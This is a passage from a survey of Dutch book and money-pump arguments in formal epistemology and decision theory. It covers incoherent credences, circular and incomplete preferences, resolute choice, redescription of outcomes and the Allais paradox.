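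Pettigrew first replies that a person with incoherent credences may follow either rule. The Dutch book then shows that such credences permit, but don't require, a series of choices that is certain to lose money. Pettigrew thinks this is still enough to make the credences irrational, since an ideally rational person's credences would neither permit nor require such choices.

A problem with the rule of maximising expected utility gives this reply some support. Suppose Cináed must pay £4 either for a bet that pays £10 if it rains or for one that pays £10 if it doesn't. His credences are 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but he also has a credence of 0.2 in each of "rain and wind" and "rain without wind", and 0.3 in each of the two corresponding states without rain. If he calculates with two states, the bet on rain has an expected gain of £2 and the bet against it has an expected gain of zero.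 If he calculates with four, the figures are reversed. If he were required to maximise expected utility, he would therefore have to choose each bet over the other, so Pettigrew suggests that the rule should only permit these choices. Hedden keeps the requirement and concludes that the credences are at fault.

Pettigrew's second reply does without bets. In Hedden's example there are three states. The person has a credence of 0.7 in state 1 and 0 in "state 2 or 3", but 0.8 in "state 1 or 2" and 0 in state 3. Pettigrew offers them a choice between two options with these utilities:

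| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 77 | 77 |
| B | 74 | 74 | 75 |

A is better than B in every state, so B is dominated. The utility of A depends only on whether state 1 holds, so its expected utility is 0.7 × 78 + 0 × 77 = 54.6. The utility of B depends only on whether state 3 holds, so its expected utility is 0.8 × 74 + 0 × 75 = 59.2. The person therefore chooses B. Bookmakers can't exploit them, but they still choose an option that is worse whatever happens, which is what was wrong with accepting a Dutch book. *A new (?) sort of Dutch Book argument* (2018) also distinguishes being exploitable from choosing a dominated option.

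Pettigrew proves that a person who maximises expected utility will always rank an option above one that it dominates if, and only if, their credences are a probability function multiplied by some number greater than 0 and no greater than 1. This almost gives the probability axioms, but it still allows credences of 0.4 in heads, 0.4 in tails and 0.8 in "heads or tails". These credences make every expected utility four-fifths of what it should be, which leaves the order of the options unchanged. To rule them out, Pettigrew brings back the usual link between credence and price for cases like Dima's, where a person has a credence of 0 in the negation of what they are betting on. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in "heads or tails" and 0 in its negation will then accept £80 for a bet that pays out £100 if the coin lands heads or tails, and will certainly lose £20.

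Pettigrew's second reply needs fewer assumptions about money, because the table lists utilities directly. It still assumes that a scale of value covers the outcomes in all three states, and that people care only about the average on that scale, not about risk. It also assumes that A's outcomes in states 2 and 3 are equally good. If they differed slightly, the person would need a separate credence for each state, and the two calculations might no longer disagree.

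### Which losses count as certain

The choice of logic affects which outcomes count as possible, and so which losses count as certain. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.3 in a mathematical conjecture and 0.3 in its negation, and sells a $1 bet on each for 30 cents. In classical logic, either the conjecture or its negation must be true, so the person will pay out $1 and lose 40 cents overall. In intuitionistic logic, which treats a statement as true only if there is a proof of it, nothing guarantees that either bet will pay out. If neither does, the person keeps the 60 cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2003 paper in which Brian Weatherson formulated probability axioms based on intuitionistic logic and gave a Dutch book argument for them. A Dutch book argument can therefore support different axioms, depending on the logic its author has already chosen.

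Whether a set of bets guarantees a loss also depends on which facts we hold fixed when we list the possible states. Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, imagines Charlotte, who has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city. She isn't certain what her own credence is, and has a credence of 0.8 that it is 0.75. A bookmaker pays her 80p for a bet on which she must pay out £1 if her credence is 0.75. It is, so she loses 20p. If we let the bookmaker hold Charlotte's credences fixed, she loses in every state, and she would count as incoherent merely for being uncertain about her own credence.

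Mahtani avoids this by borrowing the standard test for logical consistency. A set of sentences is consistent if they are all true on some interpretation of the words that keeps the meanings of logical terms such as "all" and "not". She proposes that bets show a person to be incoherent only if the person would lose money on every interpretation. Alan, for example, has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all whales are mammals. He will pay £1.10 for a pair of bets that returns exactly £1, even if "whales" means fish and "mammals" means pencils. Charlotte's bet does not show that she is incoherent, because on some interpretations the sentence about her credence is false and she wins. Mahtani shows that the Dutch book for Reflection also fails to show incoherence by this test, and leaves open whether the one for conditionalization does.

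The test makes "certain" more precise but also limits what the bets can show. Someone might know that Ann and Ben can't both win a race, yet break the additivity axiom by having too low a credence in "Ann or Ben will win". That person avoids a loss on some interpretations, because "Ann will win" and "Ben will win" are both true on them and both of the bets the person bought pay out. The test detects a failure of additivity only if the two propositions exclude each other because of their logical form.

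Mahtani reinterprets the propositions but not the payoffs. On every interpretation, Alan pays £1.10, gets back £1 and is worse off. Her version therefore keeps all the original argument's assumptions about value, including the package principle and the assumption that a pound is worth the same whatever happens.

### Valuing one thing in two ways

Defenders who treat the loss as only a symptom of inconsistency think objections about money are irrelevant. Ramsey remarked that if someone broke the laws of probability, their choices would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he called absurd. Brian Skyrms developed this remark into an interpretation of the whole argument, in which the laws of probability are conditions for valuing a bet the same way however it is described.

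Armendt calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", giving two different evaluations to the same thing at the same time. Suppose A and B can't both be true. A person who pays a total of 60 cents for separate bets on A and B, and sells a bet on "A or B" for 50 cents, has put two prices on the same arrangement. A person whose credence in a logical truth is 0.9 values a gift of $1 more than a bet on that truth, which is sure to pay $1. On this view, the bookmaker is a dramatic device that makes the inconsistency easy to see, so it doesn't matter that real people rarely meet one.

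This also applies to rewards for irrational beliefs. Maher imagines a superior being who offers a person eternal bliss for coming to believe that pigs can fly. Taking the offer may be sensible. Armendt holds that a rich enough reward can make inconsistent beliefs worth having without making them consistent.

The person no longer has to fear losing money, but the argument still needs several assumptions about value. The payoffs must represent everything the person cares about, or two arrangements with the same payoffs might differ in value to that person. Someone who likes having two tickets in their pocket can consistently pay more for the pair than for the single bet on "A or B". The package principle must also hold, since without it the prices of the separate bets don't determine the price of the pair. Some violations, such as a credence above 1, are also not clearly cases of valuing one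 thing in two ways. To explain what is wrong with such a credence, Armendt appeals to the principle that it is never worth paying to risk a loss with no prospect of gain, and allows that this may be more than a principle of consistency.

A defender could try to derive these assumptions from the axioms of a theory of expected utility, which make the values of separate bets add up as the package principle requires. Skyrms points out that a serious critic of Dutch book arguments must therefore also question utility theory. But Armendt notes that the axioms may not convince someone who doubts the package principle, because decision theorists choose some of them to get this result. Richard Jeffrey, for example, wrote that one axiom in his own theory "is there because we need it".

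### Beliefs that make prices fair

In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) denies that incoherent credences are fundamentally a fault in a person's preferences. He imagines beings who have beliefs but no preferences. If one of them is more confident that it will rain than that it will rain or snow, its beliefs are faulty, and it seems far-fetched to explain that fault by how it would bet if it acquired preferences.

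Christensen also argues that defenders of the preference reading can't consistently claim that having a belief just is having certain preferences. If a strong belief in rain necessarily included a willingness to pay for a bet on rain, it would be natural to think that it also included a strong belief in "rain or snow". But then nobody could break the law that "rain or snow" is at least as probable as rain, and there would be no point in telling people to obey it. If someone can strongly believe in rain without strongly believing in "rain or snow", they can presumably also strongly believe in rain without being willing to pay for the bet.

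Instead of offering a definition, Christensen proposes that a credence justifies certain prices. A credence of 2/3 "sanctions as fair" a bet at odds of two to one, other things being equal. The person doesn't have to accept the bet, and may have good reason to refuse it if they dislike risk or don't value every dollar equally. If someone can work out by reasoning alone how to turn a set of odds into a sure loss, something is wrong with the odds, and so with any beliefs that sanction all of them. Christensen offers this as intuitive support for the probability axioms, but says it falls well short of a proof.

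The phrase "other things being equal" now includes the assumptions about value, which are that the person cares only about the money, values each unit of it the same in every state, and doesn't mind risk. Christensen's argument also still depends on the package principle, because he infers a fault in the beliefs from a fault in the set of odds, and the beliefs sanction those odds one at a time.

Maher replied in *Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments* (1997) that arguments of this kind beg the question against their most serious opponents. The cautious person with a coin of unknown bias thinks that credences of 0.3 in heads and 0.3 in tails are a reasonable response to having no evidence. On this view, those credences sanction buying a bet on heads for 30 cents, but not selling one for less than 70. These prices don't lead to a sure loss. Insisting that a credence must sanction one price for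 both buying and selling assumes much of what the argument was meant to establish.

Maher recommended replacing Dutch book arguments with a derivation from axioms of preference. The derivation does not need the package principle as a separate premise. But as Schervish and colleagues pointed out, we can infer a person's credences from their preferences only if we assume that some prize has the same value in every state.

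*Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen 2001) presents a later version of the argument using "simple agents", who value only money and value it in direct proportion to its amount. A Dutch book is clearly bad for a simple agent. If the agent's credences led to it, they are irrational. The same credences should then be irrational in anyone, because whether a belief is reasonable doesn't depend on what the believer wants. The assumptions about value are true of simple agents by stipulation, so it no longer matters that they are false of most people.

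*Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* sets out a similar argument in more detail. For any person X with incoherent credences, there could be a person Y who has the same credences, maximises expected utility, and cares only about the money she can make from whichever transaction is in front of her. Y accepts each bet in the Dutch book and ends up with a loss she could have avoided. Her desires are odd but not irrational, and nothing is wrong with how she makes decisions, so the fault must lie in her credences, which X shares.

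Hedden's objection applies here too. If Y has Cináed's credences and maximises expected utility, she will price a £100 bet on rain at £75, not £60, and may never accept the bets that make up the Dutch book. The post raises a different difficulty. Y has to ignore her other transactions, or she might refuse the last bet because of the ones she has already made. But if she cares only about the current transaction, she doesn't care about the total, which is the only thing certain to be negative. It would be more convincing to call her choices irrational if she wanted to end up with as much money as possible, but then the argument would have to explain why she accepts bets that together are sure to lose her money.

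## How circular preferences lead to paying for nothing

Unlike a Dutch book, a money pump needs no bets, because the person knows what each trade will bring. Mr. S., the job candidate from 1955, prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate post (B), B to the assistant post (C), and C to A. In Gustafsson's retelling, Mr. S. already holds the contract for A, and a dean charges him $20 for each switch, from A to C, then to B, then back to A. He ends up with his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

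One payment is enough for the argument. A souring of an option is the same option made worse in one respect the agent cares about. Let A⁻ be the full professorship with $20 less in the bank. If Mr. S. makes the first two switches for free and pays $20 for the last, he ends up with A⁻, though he could have kept A by refusing to trade.

Circular preferences need not come from carelessness. Gustafsson describes someone who can taste the difference between one lump of sugar in their coffee and three, but not between one and two or between two and three. They prefer the taste of three lumps to one, but when they can't taste a difference, they prefer less sugar. They therefore prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Someone who always prefers what most people prefer can also have circular preferences, because one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

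### Looking ahead

Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees where the trades are leading can stop trading. Losing money to someone better informed is not irrational, so the argument has to assume that Mr. S. knows the whole series of offers in advance. He can then use backward induction, which means predicting what he would do at the last offer and working back to the first.

At the last offer, he would pay to exchange B for A⁻, so accepting B at the second offer would leave him with A⁻. He prefers C to A⁻, so he would refuse the second offer and keep C. The first offer is then a choice between C and A. He prefers C, so he trades once, pays nothing and becomes an assistant professor.

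Wlodek Rabinowicz blocked this escape in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) by having the dean repeat any offer that Mr. S. refuses, up to exactly three offers in total. If Mr. S. refuses the first offer, he will accept it the second time, then exchange C for B at the third and end up with B. If he accepts it at the start, he will end up with A⁻, which he prefers to B, so he makes all three trades.

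This calculation assumes that Mr. S. would go on choosing rationally even after an irrational choice. Dougherty (2014), in *A Deluxe Money Pump*, points out that Mr. S. could reach some of the positions he has to consider only by making two mistakes in a row. Someone in that position might well doubt that their next choice will be rational, and if they can't predict that it will be, the earlier steps no longer follow.

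Dougherty's own version doesn't use backward induction. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. However much ice cream she has, she prefers another pint of strawberry to another pint of vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla and a small fee, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Each trade improves her position whatever she does about the other two. If she makes all three, she has the same three pints and less money.

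The argument assumes that Jones's preferences hold "however much ice cream she has," which lets her value each trade separately from the others. The package principle serves the same purpose in a Dutch book. As Dougherty admits, the argument doesn't apply to someone whose preferences are circular only when they have a single pint. It also doesn't apply to Mr. S., who can't hold three professorships at once.

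### The Upfront Money Pump

In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) solve the problem by reversing the order of the offers and ending the series as soon as the agent accepts one. The agent, Mr. S., starts with A. He prefers A to A⁻, A⁻ to B, B to C, and C to A. A node is a point at which he has to choose.

| Node | If he accepts | If he refuses |
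|---|---|---|
| 1 | He gets A⁻ and the offers stop | He goes to node 2 |
| 2 | He gets B and the offers stop | He goes to node 3 |
| 3 | He gets C | He keeps A |

At node 3 he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Refusing at node 2 would lead to C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. Refusing at node 1 would lead to B, and he prefers A⁻ to B, so he takes A⁻. He pays the dean $20 to go away, although he could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three offers.

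Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so the argument doesn't have to assume that Mr. S. would stay rational after a mistake. Suppose that it were rational to refuse at both node 1 and node 2. At node 2 he would then still trust himself to choose rationally, and would expect to take C at node 3. But he prefers B to C, so refusing at node 2 would not be rational. Suppose instead that it were rational to refuse at node 1 only. He would then take B at node 2. Since he could foresee this and prefers A⁻ to B, refusing at node 1 would not be rational either, so the only rational choice there is to pay.

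The same method works for a circle of any length, and it can cost the person far more than $20. If they would always pay one cent more for the option they prefer, however much they had already agreed to pay, a long enough series of offers makes them hand over more than $1 million at the first node. Gustafsson thinks the amount doesn't matter to the argument, because any payment for something the person could have kept for free is a sign that something is wrong.

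One might object that Mr. S. is right to pay, because he can't make his later self refuse B and C. A is therefore unavailable to him at node 1, and A⁻ is the best he can get. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given Mr. S.'s preferences, but says the argument is against those preferences. A is unavailable only because Mr. S. prefers B to C and C to A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz are more cautious in their joint paper and leave open whether exploitability shows that circular preferences are irrational.

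### What the premises assume about value

Apart from backward induction, the argument has six main premises:

1. A person who prefers X to Y would still prefer X after some small loss in a respect they care about.
2. A⁻ is worse than A in one such respect and the same in all others.
3. Only the options a person can still reach matter to what they should choose.
4. The person's preferences stay the same throughout.
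5. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
6. If certain preferences would force a person to be irrational in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

The premise about small losses rules out a simple defence: having circular preferences but never paying for anything. The premise is less obvious for people who care only about things that come in fixed steps. If someone cares only about whole cents and X is worth one cent more than Y, no payment is small enough to leave them better off after trading Y for X. Gustafsson suggests replacing the payment with a small chance of having to pay. This repair is reasonable, but it assumes a special case of the continuity axiom, which says that a small enough risk of something worse can't outweigh a definite preference.

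The loss doesn't have to be money. For someone who doesn't want more money, it would have to be something else, such as time or comfort. The loss must also bring nothing they value in return. If Mr. S. enjoys haggling, or is glad to help a dean who is short of cash, then A with $20 less is not simply worse than A. The trader's motives don't matter. Dougherty imagines the ice-cream seller as a kindly old man who lets customers name their own fee, and Jones still ends up poorer and "better off in no respect". We can know that she is better off in no respect only if we already have a full list of what she cares about.

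The third premise, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, is that lost opportunities are irrelevant. Whether Mr. S. could have had A must not affect how he compares A⁻ with B. If it did, he might prefer B to paying for something he could have kept, and refuse the first offer.

If Mr. S.'s preferences changed between offers, each trade could be an improvement when he made it, and there would be no single set of preferences to criticise. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in changing one's preferences, but he argues that if Mr. S. has to give up his circular preferences to avoid paying, the money-pump argument has succeeded.

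Given the last premise, it doesn't matter how often anyone meets such a dean. Gustafsson defends this premise by arguing that whether people are rational shouldn't depend on the situation they happen to be in.

In 2020, Johanna Thoma questioned whether money-pump arguments can combine backward induction with a judgement about the whole series of choices. Someone using backward induction judges each choice by the options still open at that point, while someone who complains about the result judges the series by the options open at the start. A person who only wants to do as well as possible from now on may see no reason to accept the second standard. Gustafsson replies that the two standards never conflict for someone who obeys expected utility theory, and that if other preferences make it impossible to satisfy both, that is what the argument was meant to show. This reply works against anyone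 who accepts both standards, but it gives no independent reason to accept the second.

### Keeping to a plan

Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, the policy of carrying out a plan even when one would now prefer to abandon it. A resolute Mr. S. decides at the start to refuse every offer. At node 3 he prefers C to A, but he keeps A as planned and pays nothing.

Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to choose against one's own preference at the moment of choice. The descriptions of A and C are supposed to include everything Mr. S. cares about, so if he prefers C, nothing is left that could count in favour of A. Gustafsson accepts that Mr. S. had a good reason to adopt the plan, since without it he would have ended up with A⁻. But he thinks a defender can't use that reason to justify completing the plan, because at node 3 the alternative to A is C rather than A⁻.

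Mr. S. could also stick to his plan in three other ways. He might change his preferences when he adopts the plan, but then he would no longer have the preferences he was trying to defend. He might make himself unable to accept later offers, as Odysseus did by having himself tied to the mast. Gustafsson objects that this adds an option to the original problem, and that we could set a high enough price on that option to make it unattractive. Or Mr. S. might value sticking to his plans for its own sake. This value would then belong in the description of the outcomes, and Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care about a plan once the reasons for adopting it have gone. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal decision theory, which places no limits on what people may want.

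Gustafsson's answer is convincing if reasons for a choice can come only from the person's present preferences among the options that remain. But this is the third premise again, which a resolute person denies. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (Rabinowicz 2006) argues that people who are competent at logic and mathematics can be exploited only if they decide each issue separately instead of deciding on all of them together. Deciding everything together is often demanding and inconvenient, especially when the opportunities are spread over time. On this view, the argument supports the more modest conclusion that people who want to be free to decide things one at a time had better avoid circular preferences, but it doesn't show that such preferences are irrational in themselves.

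### Gaps in preferences

Avoiding circular preferences is a weaker requirement than any full set of axioms for expected utility theory. Gustafsson defends the four axioms in the order completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, because each argument after the first assumes all the earlier axioms.

Completeness rules out preferential gaps, in which a person doesn't prefer either option and isn't indifferent between them. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses the choice between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. The usual test for a gap is to improve or worsen one option slightly. If someone is indifferent between the two careers, adding $100 a year to the law salary should make them prefer law. If they still have no preference, they have a gap. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) analyses such tests and concludes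 that the results need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

Suppose a woman has an offer from a law firm (A) and another from an orchestra (B). She has no preference between them, and still has none if the law firm's salary falls slightly (A⁻). She could exchange A for B and then B for A⁻ without either exchange going against her preferences, and would end up with a worse version of the job she started with. But she doesn't have to make the second exchange, and if she stops at B, she has only swapped one job for another.

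To get a payment that she is required to make, Gustafsson adds a principle of precaution. If moving on could lead to something worse than what a person can have now, and couldn't lead to anything they prefer, they should not move on. He then describes four offers, where accepting any one ends the series and refusing them all leaves her with A:

| Offer | What she gets if she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻, the law job at a slightly lower salary |
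| 2 | A⁻⁻, the law job at a lower salary still |
| 3 | B, the orchestra job |
| 4 | B⁻, the orchestra job at a slightly lower salary |

At the fourth offer she has a gap between B⁻ and A, so she might choose either. Refusing B at the third offer could therefore leave her with B⁻ and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B, so by precaution she accepts B. This means that at the second offer she has a gap between A⁻⁻ and B, and again might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with A⁻⁻, which is worse than A⁻, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to A⁻. So she accepts the first offer and takes a pay cut in a job she already had.

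In 2023, Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen replied that a person with gaps can avoid all such losses by never taking an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, the woman can't take A⁻⁻ after refusing A⁻, or B⁻ after refusing B. She ends up with either A or B and never accepts a lower salary.

If her strict preferences are transitive and she looks ahead, the rule never makes her act against a preference. Suppose she turned down X, and the rule now forbids Y because Y is worse than X. The rule could force her to act against a preference only if the remaining option, Z, were worse than Y. But then Z would be worse than X too, and she would have foreseen that turning down X could only get her something worse, so she would not have turned it down.

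Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proves a more general result that also covers choices under uncertainty. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* argues instead that incomplete preferences lead to strategies that are worse than an available alternative. Wentworth had previously thought that an agent could safely leave two pizza toppings unranked and refuse to trade either for the other.

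Another worry is that a person who follows the rule for long enough will end up behaving as if they had no gaps, because each refusal limits what they may choose later. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule standing between hay and water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but this doesn't mean it prefers hay to water. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* also shows that, for agents who don't know what choices lie ahead, the rule can fill only a limited number of gaps, and none if no new options appear.

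Gustafsson considers a similar policy, keeping to a plan unless one prefers to abandon it, and argues that rationality can't require it. The woman's only reason for avoiding B⁻ was that she could have had B, and by the fourth offer B is no longer available. But Thornley and Petersen need only claim that she may follow the rule, not that she must. Gustafsson holds that she should take precautions even if she is certain that she will never accept B⁻, because whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will do later. Yet he allows that it can depend on what they expect to do, and someone who is sure that she will follow the rule seems to have nothing to guard against. So the argument for completeness is weaker than the one against circular preferences, because the woman, unlike Mr. S., can avoid paying without choosing something she likes less.

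### Transitivity, independence and continuity

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that the classic money pump covers only circles of strict preference, and that transitivity rules out more than these. For example, a coffee drinker who cares only about taste might be indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, but prefer three to one. These preferences break transitivity without forming a circle of strict preference.

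Gustafsson's simplest way to turn these preferences into a circle is to add small charges, on the assumption that any charge breaks a tie. But this assumption is itself a special case of transitivity. His other method uses gambles. Suppose that the number of lumps depends on the colour of a ball drawn from a bag:

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
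| Second | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The first gamble is better than the second if the ball is red, and just as good otherwise. Likewise, the second is better than the third if the ball is green, and the third is better than the first if it is blue. If the coffee drinker follows the principle that one should prefer a gamble that is better in one case and at least as good in the others, she has a circle of strict preferences, and the Upfront Money Pump applies. But if the three colours are equally likely, all three gambles offer the same chances of the same cups. Someone who cares only about those chances will be indifferent between the gambles and will reject the principle.

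Someone violates independence if they prefer Paris to Rome but prefer a coin toss between Rome and staying at home to a coin toss between Paris and staying at home. Suppose they hold a ticket that sends them to Rome if the coin lands heads. A travel agent offers to leave the ticket as it is for £1. If they refuse to pay and the coin lands heads, the travel agent will offer them Paris instead of Rome.

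They know they would accept Paris, so refusing to pay means choosing the toss between Paris and home. They prefer the toss between Rome and home, even with £1 less, so they pay. However the coin lands, they are £1 worse off than if they had refused both offers. This assumes that staying at home is the same outcome whether the coin might have sent them to Paris or to Rome.

The money pump for this case needs neither completeness nor transitivity. Gustafsson uses both to extend the argument to someone who prefers Paris to Rome but is indifferent between the two tosses. If Paris costs slightly more, they still prefer it to Rome, but they now prefer the toss that includes Rome to the one that includes Paris. This puts them in the same position as the first traveller.

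The argument for continuity is not quite a money pump, because the agent, unlike Mr. S., gets something for what they give up. Suppose someone prefers two chocolate bars to one, and one to sudden death, but won't accept any risk of death for the chance of a second bar. If they have two bars and some risk of death, they will give up a fixed piece of the second bar to remove the risk, however small it is. Gustafsson therefore needs a further principle against giving up a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small change, and he concedes that it may be less plausible than the principle against paying for nothing.

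Gustafsson also notes that some preferences break continuity but satisfy the other three axioms, and that no money pump can inflict a certain loss on someone who has them. One example is a preference for minimising the chance of the worst outcome before considering anything else. In the opposite case, a person will pay a fixed price for any chance, however small, of a great prize. Gustafsson calls this fanatical, but accepts that it might be justified if the prize were worth infinitely more than the alternative. He finds the argument for continuity compelling only for people whose preferences contain no rationally permissible infinite differences in value.

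## How redescribing outcomes removes any inconsistency

Some circular preferences seem reasonable. The philosopher John Broome imagined a man called Maurice who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to going mountaineering, and going mountaineering to staying at home. Filipović (2024) gives Maurice's reasons in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Cities bore Maurice, so he would rather stay at home than go to Rome. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather go to Rome than climb. But he would rather climb than stay at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. Going to Rome instead doesn't trouble him, because he thinks of that as cultured.

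If the only outcomes are home, Rome and mountaineering, Maurice breaks the transitivity axiom. But staying at home means something different to him depending on what he turned down. If we count it as two outcomes, he has four to rank, and he ranks them in this order:

1. Home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home, having turned down mountaineering

This ranking is transitive, and all three of his choices follow from it. Broome calls the step "reindividuation", because it changes what counts as one outcome.

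Politeness can produce a similar circle. In a case that Mamou takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and the host eats the other. The guest would take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But if the choice is between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. These preferences run in a circle only if taking the big apple is the same outcome whatever it leaves for the host. If we treat it as two outcomes, the guest ranks the big apple with the orange left over first, then the orange, then the small apple, and last the big apple with the small one left over.

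Sen's own examples involve menus of different sizes. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses one in which a woman shares cake with another person. She takes the middle-sized piece when there are three, but the smallest when only the two smaller pieces are offered. No ranking of the three pieces could lead to both choices, since she picks the middle piece over the smallest in the first case and the smallest over the middle piece in the second. If we describe each option by what it leaves for the other person, the two menus have no options in common and the conflict disappears. We could also describe the pieces by their rank in size, and then she takes the second-largest piece both times.

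In another example, someone accepts an invitation to tea but declines when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The longer menu gives the guest new information about the host. "Tea with someone who keeps cocaine" is a different outcome from tea with an ordinary acquaintance, and few people would object to the distinction.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, used these examples to argue that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. He did not use them to defend the axioms.

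### The same rescue for a bad reason

Filipović compares Maurice with a less sympathetic character, Herb. Herb is buying shares in a car company, and his only objective is a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He doesn't believe that the return on a share depends on which other share is on offer. He just hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen, and likes it when the alternative is Renault.

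The step that made Maurice's preferences consistent also works for Herb's, even though Herb's look irrational. If we split Fiat into two outcomes, his ranking is Fiat when the alternative is Renault, then Renault, then Volkswagen, then Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. This ranking has the same structure as Maurice's.

The description of Herb leaves it slightly unclear what he cares about. If he cares only about his return, a Fiat share is worth the same to him whatever the alternative is, and splitting it into different outcomes misrepresents him. If his hatred of certain pairings also matters to him, he differs from Maurice mainly in having a less sensible reason. His choices are the same either way, so someone who saw only those choices could not tell whether he was confused about his investments or had odd but consistent likes and dislikes.

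### A method that works for any choices

The method needs no story about cowardice or car shares. Take any three options, A, B and C, and describe each one by what it is offered against. Let A/B stand for "A when the alternative is B", and so on. The three options become six outcomes:

| Choice | Outcomes compared |
|---|---|
| A or B | A/B and B/A |
| B or C | B/C and C/B |
| A or C | A/C and C/A |

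Each of the six outcomes appears in only one row. In each row, we can assign a utility of 1 to the outcome the person prefers and 0 to the other, or 1 to both if the person is indifferent. A ranking by numbers is always transitive, and this one matches the person's preferences in every row.

An agent who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A has cyclic preferences, but the cycle disappears if each outcome's description includes the rejected option. If A/B means getting A when B was the alternative, we can assign a utility of 1 to A/B, B/C and C/A, and 0 to B/A, C/B and A/C. These preferences are not cyclic because the B that loses to A is now a different outcome from the B that beats C. Transitivity restricts choices only when the same outcome appears in more than one of them.

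If a person is never indifferent, there are eight possible patterns of choice between pairs of the options A, B and C. Six of them follow a ranking of the three options, and the other two are circles. Transitivity rules out the two circles when it is applied to the original three outcomes, but it rules out none of the eight patterns when it is applied to the six new ones.

The same construction works for any number of options. With n options, we get n(n − 1) outcomes of the form "X when the alternative is Y", and each still appears in only one pairwise choice. For choices from menus of more than two options, as in the cake example, we can label each option with the whole menu.

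Transitivity still applies to the new outcomes, but nobody could face a choice between most pairs of them. The six outcomes make fifteen pairs, and only the three in the table are possible choices. Maurice's ranking implies that he would rather stay at home having turned down Rome than stay at home having turned down mountaineering. We could ask him whether that is true, but we can't offer him the choice, because each outcome specifies a different option as his only alternative.

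The construction proves that transitivity forbids no choices if we may describe outcomes in as much detail as we like, but not that everyone with apparently circular preferences has a transitive ranking in mind. Baccelli and Mongin quote the philosopher James Dreier, who points out that we might be able to make sense of someone's choices by attributing an unusual extra preference to them. But if they don't have that preference, they may really be violating transitivity.

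Mr. S. cares about rank and salary, and neither depends on which other post he was offered. The utilities of 1 and 0 would reproduce his choices but misdescribe what he cares about.

His choices also don't determine which outcome to split. Maurice's circle disappears whether we split staying at home or mountaineering. If we split mountaineering, the ranking is mountaineering instead of staying at home, then home, then Rome, then mountaineering instead of visiting Rome. This would suit someone who enjoys proving their courage by leaving the house but finds mountaineering a poor substitute for a city. It doesn't fit Maurice, but only because of the reasons he gives for his choices.

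Redescribing outcomes can also protect someone from a money pump. In the Upfront Money Pump, Mr. S. pays the dean at the first offer because he prefers A⁻, the full professorship (A) with $20 less in the bank, to B, the associate post. Gustafsson considers the reply that Mr. S. might prefer A⁻ to B but also prefer B to "A⁻ when I could have kept A". Mr. S. would then refuse the first offer. Gustafsson accepts that without limits on such distinctions, any sequence of choices could be rational.

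### Disappointment

Redescription can also remove violations of the independence axiom. The traveller in the previous section preferred Paris to Rome, but preferred a coin toss between Rome and home to one between Paris and home. This violates independence if home is the same outcome in both tosses. But missing Paris might be more disappointing than missing Rome. Suppose Paris has a utility of 10 and Rome 9, while staying at home has a utility of 3 after missing Paris and 5 after missing Rome. The toss with Rome then has an expected utility of 7 and the toss with Paris 6.5, so the traveller's preferences fit expected utility theory.

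The best-known challenge to independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais meant it as an argument about how a rational person should choose, although later writers often treated it as evidence about how people do choose. One ball is drawn at random from an urn containing a hundred numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of francs:

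| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais recommended the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. In the first choice, a person can have a fortune for certain, and it seems prudent not to risk it. In the second, they will probably win nothing whatever they do, so they may as well accept a slightly smaller chance of a much larger prize.

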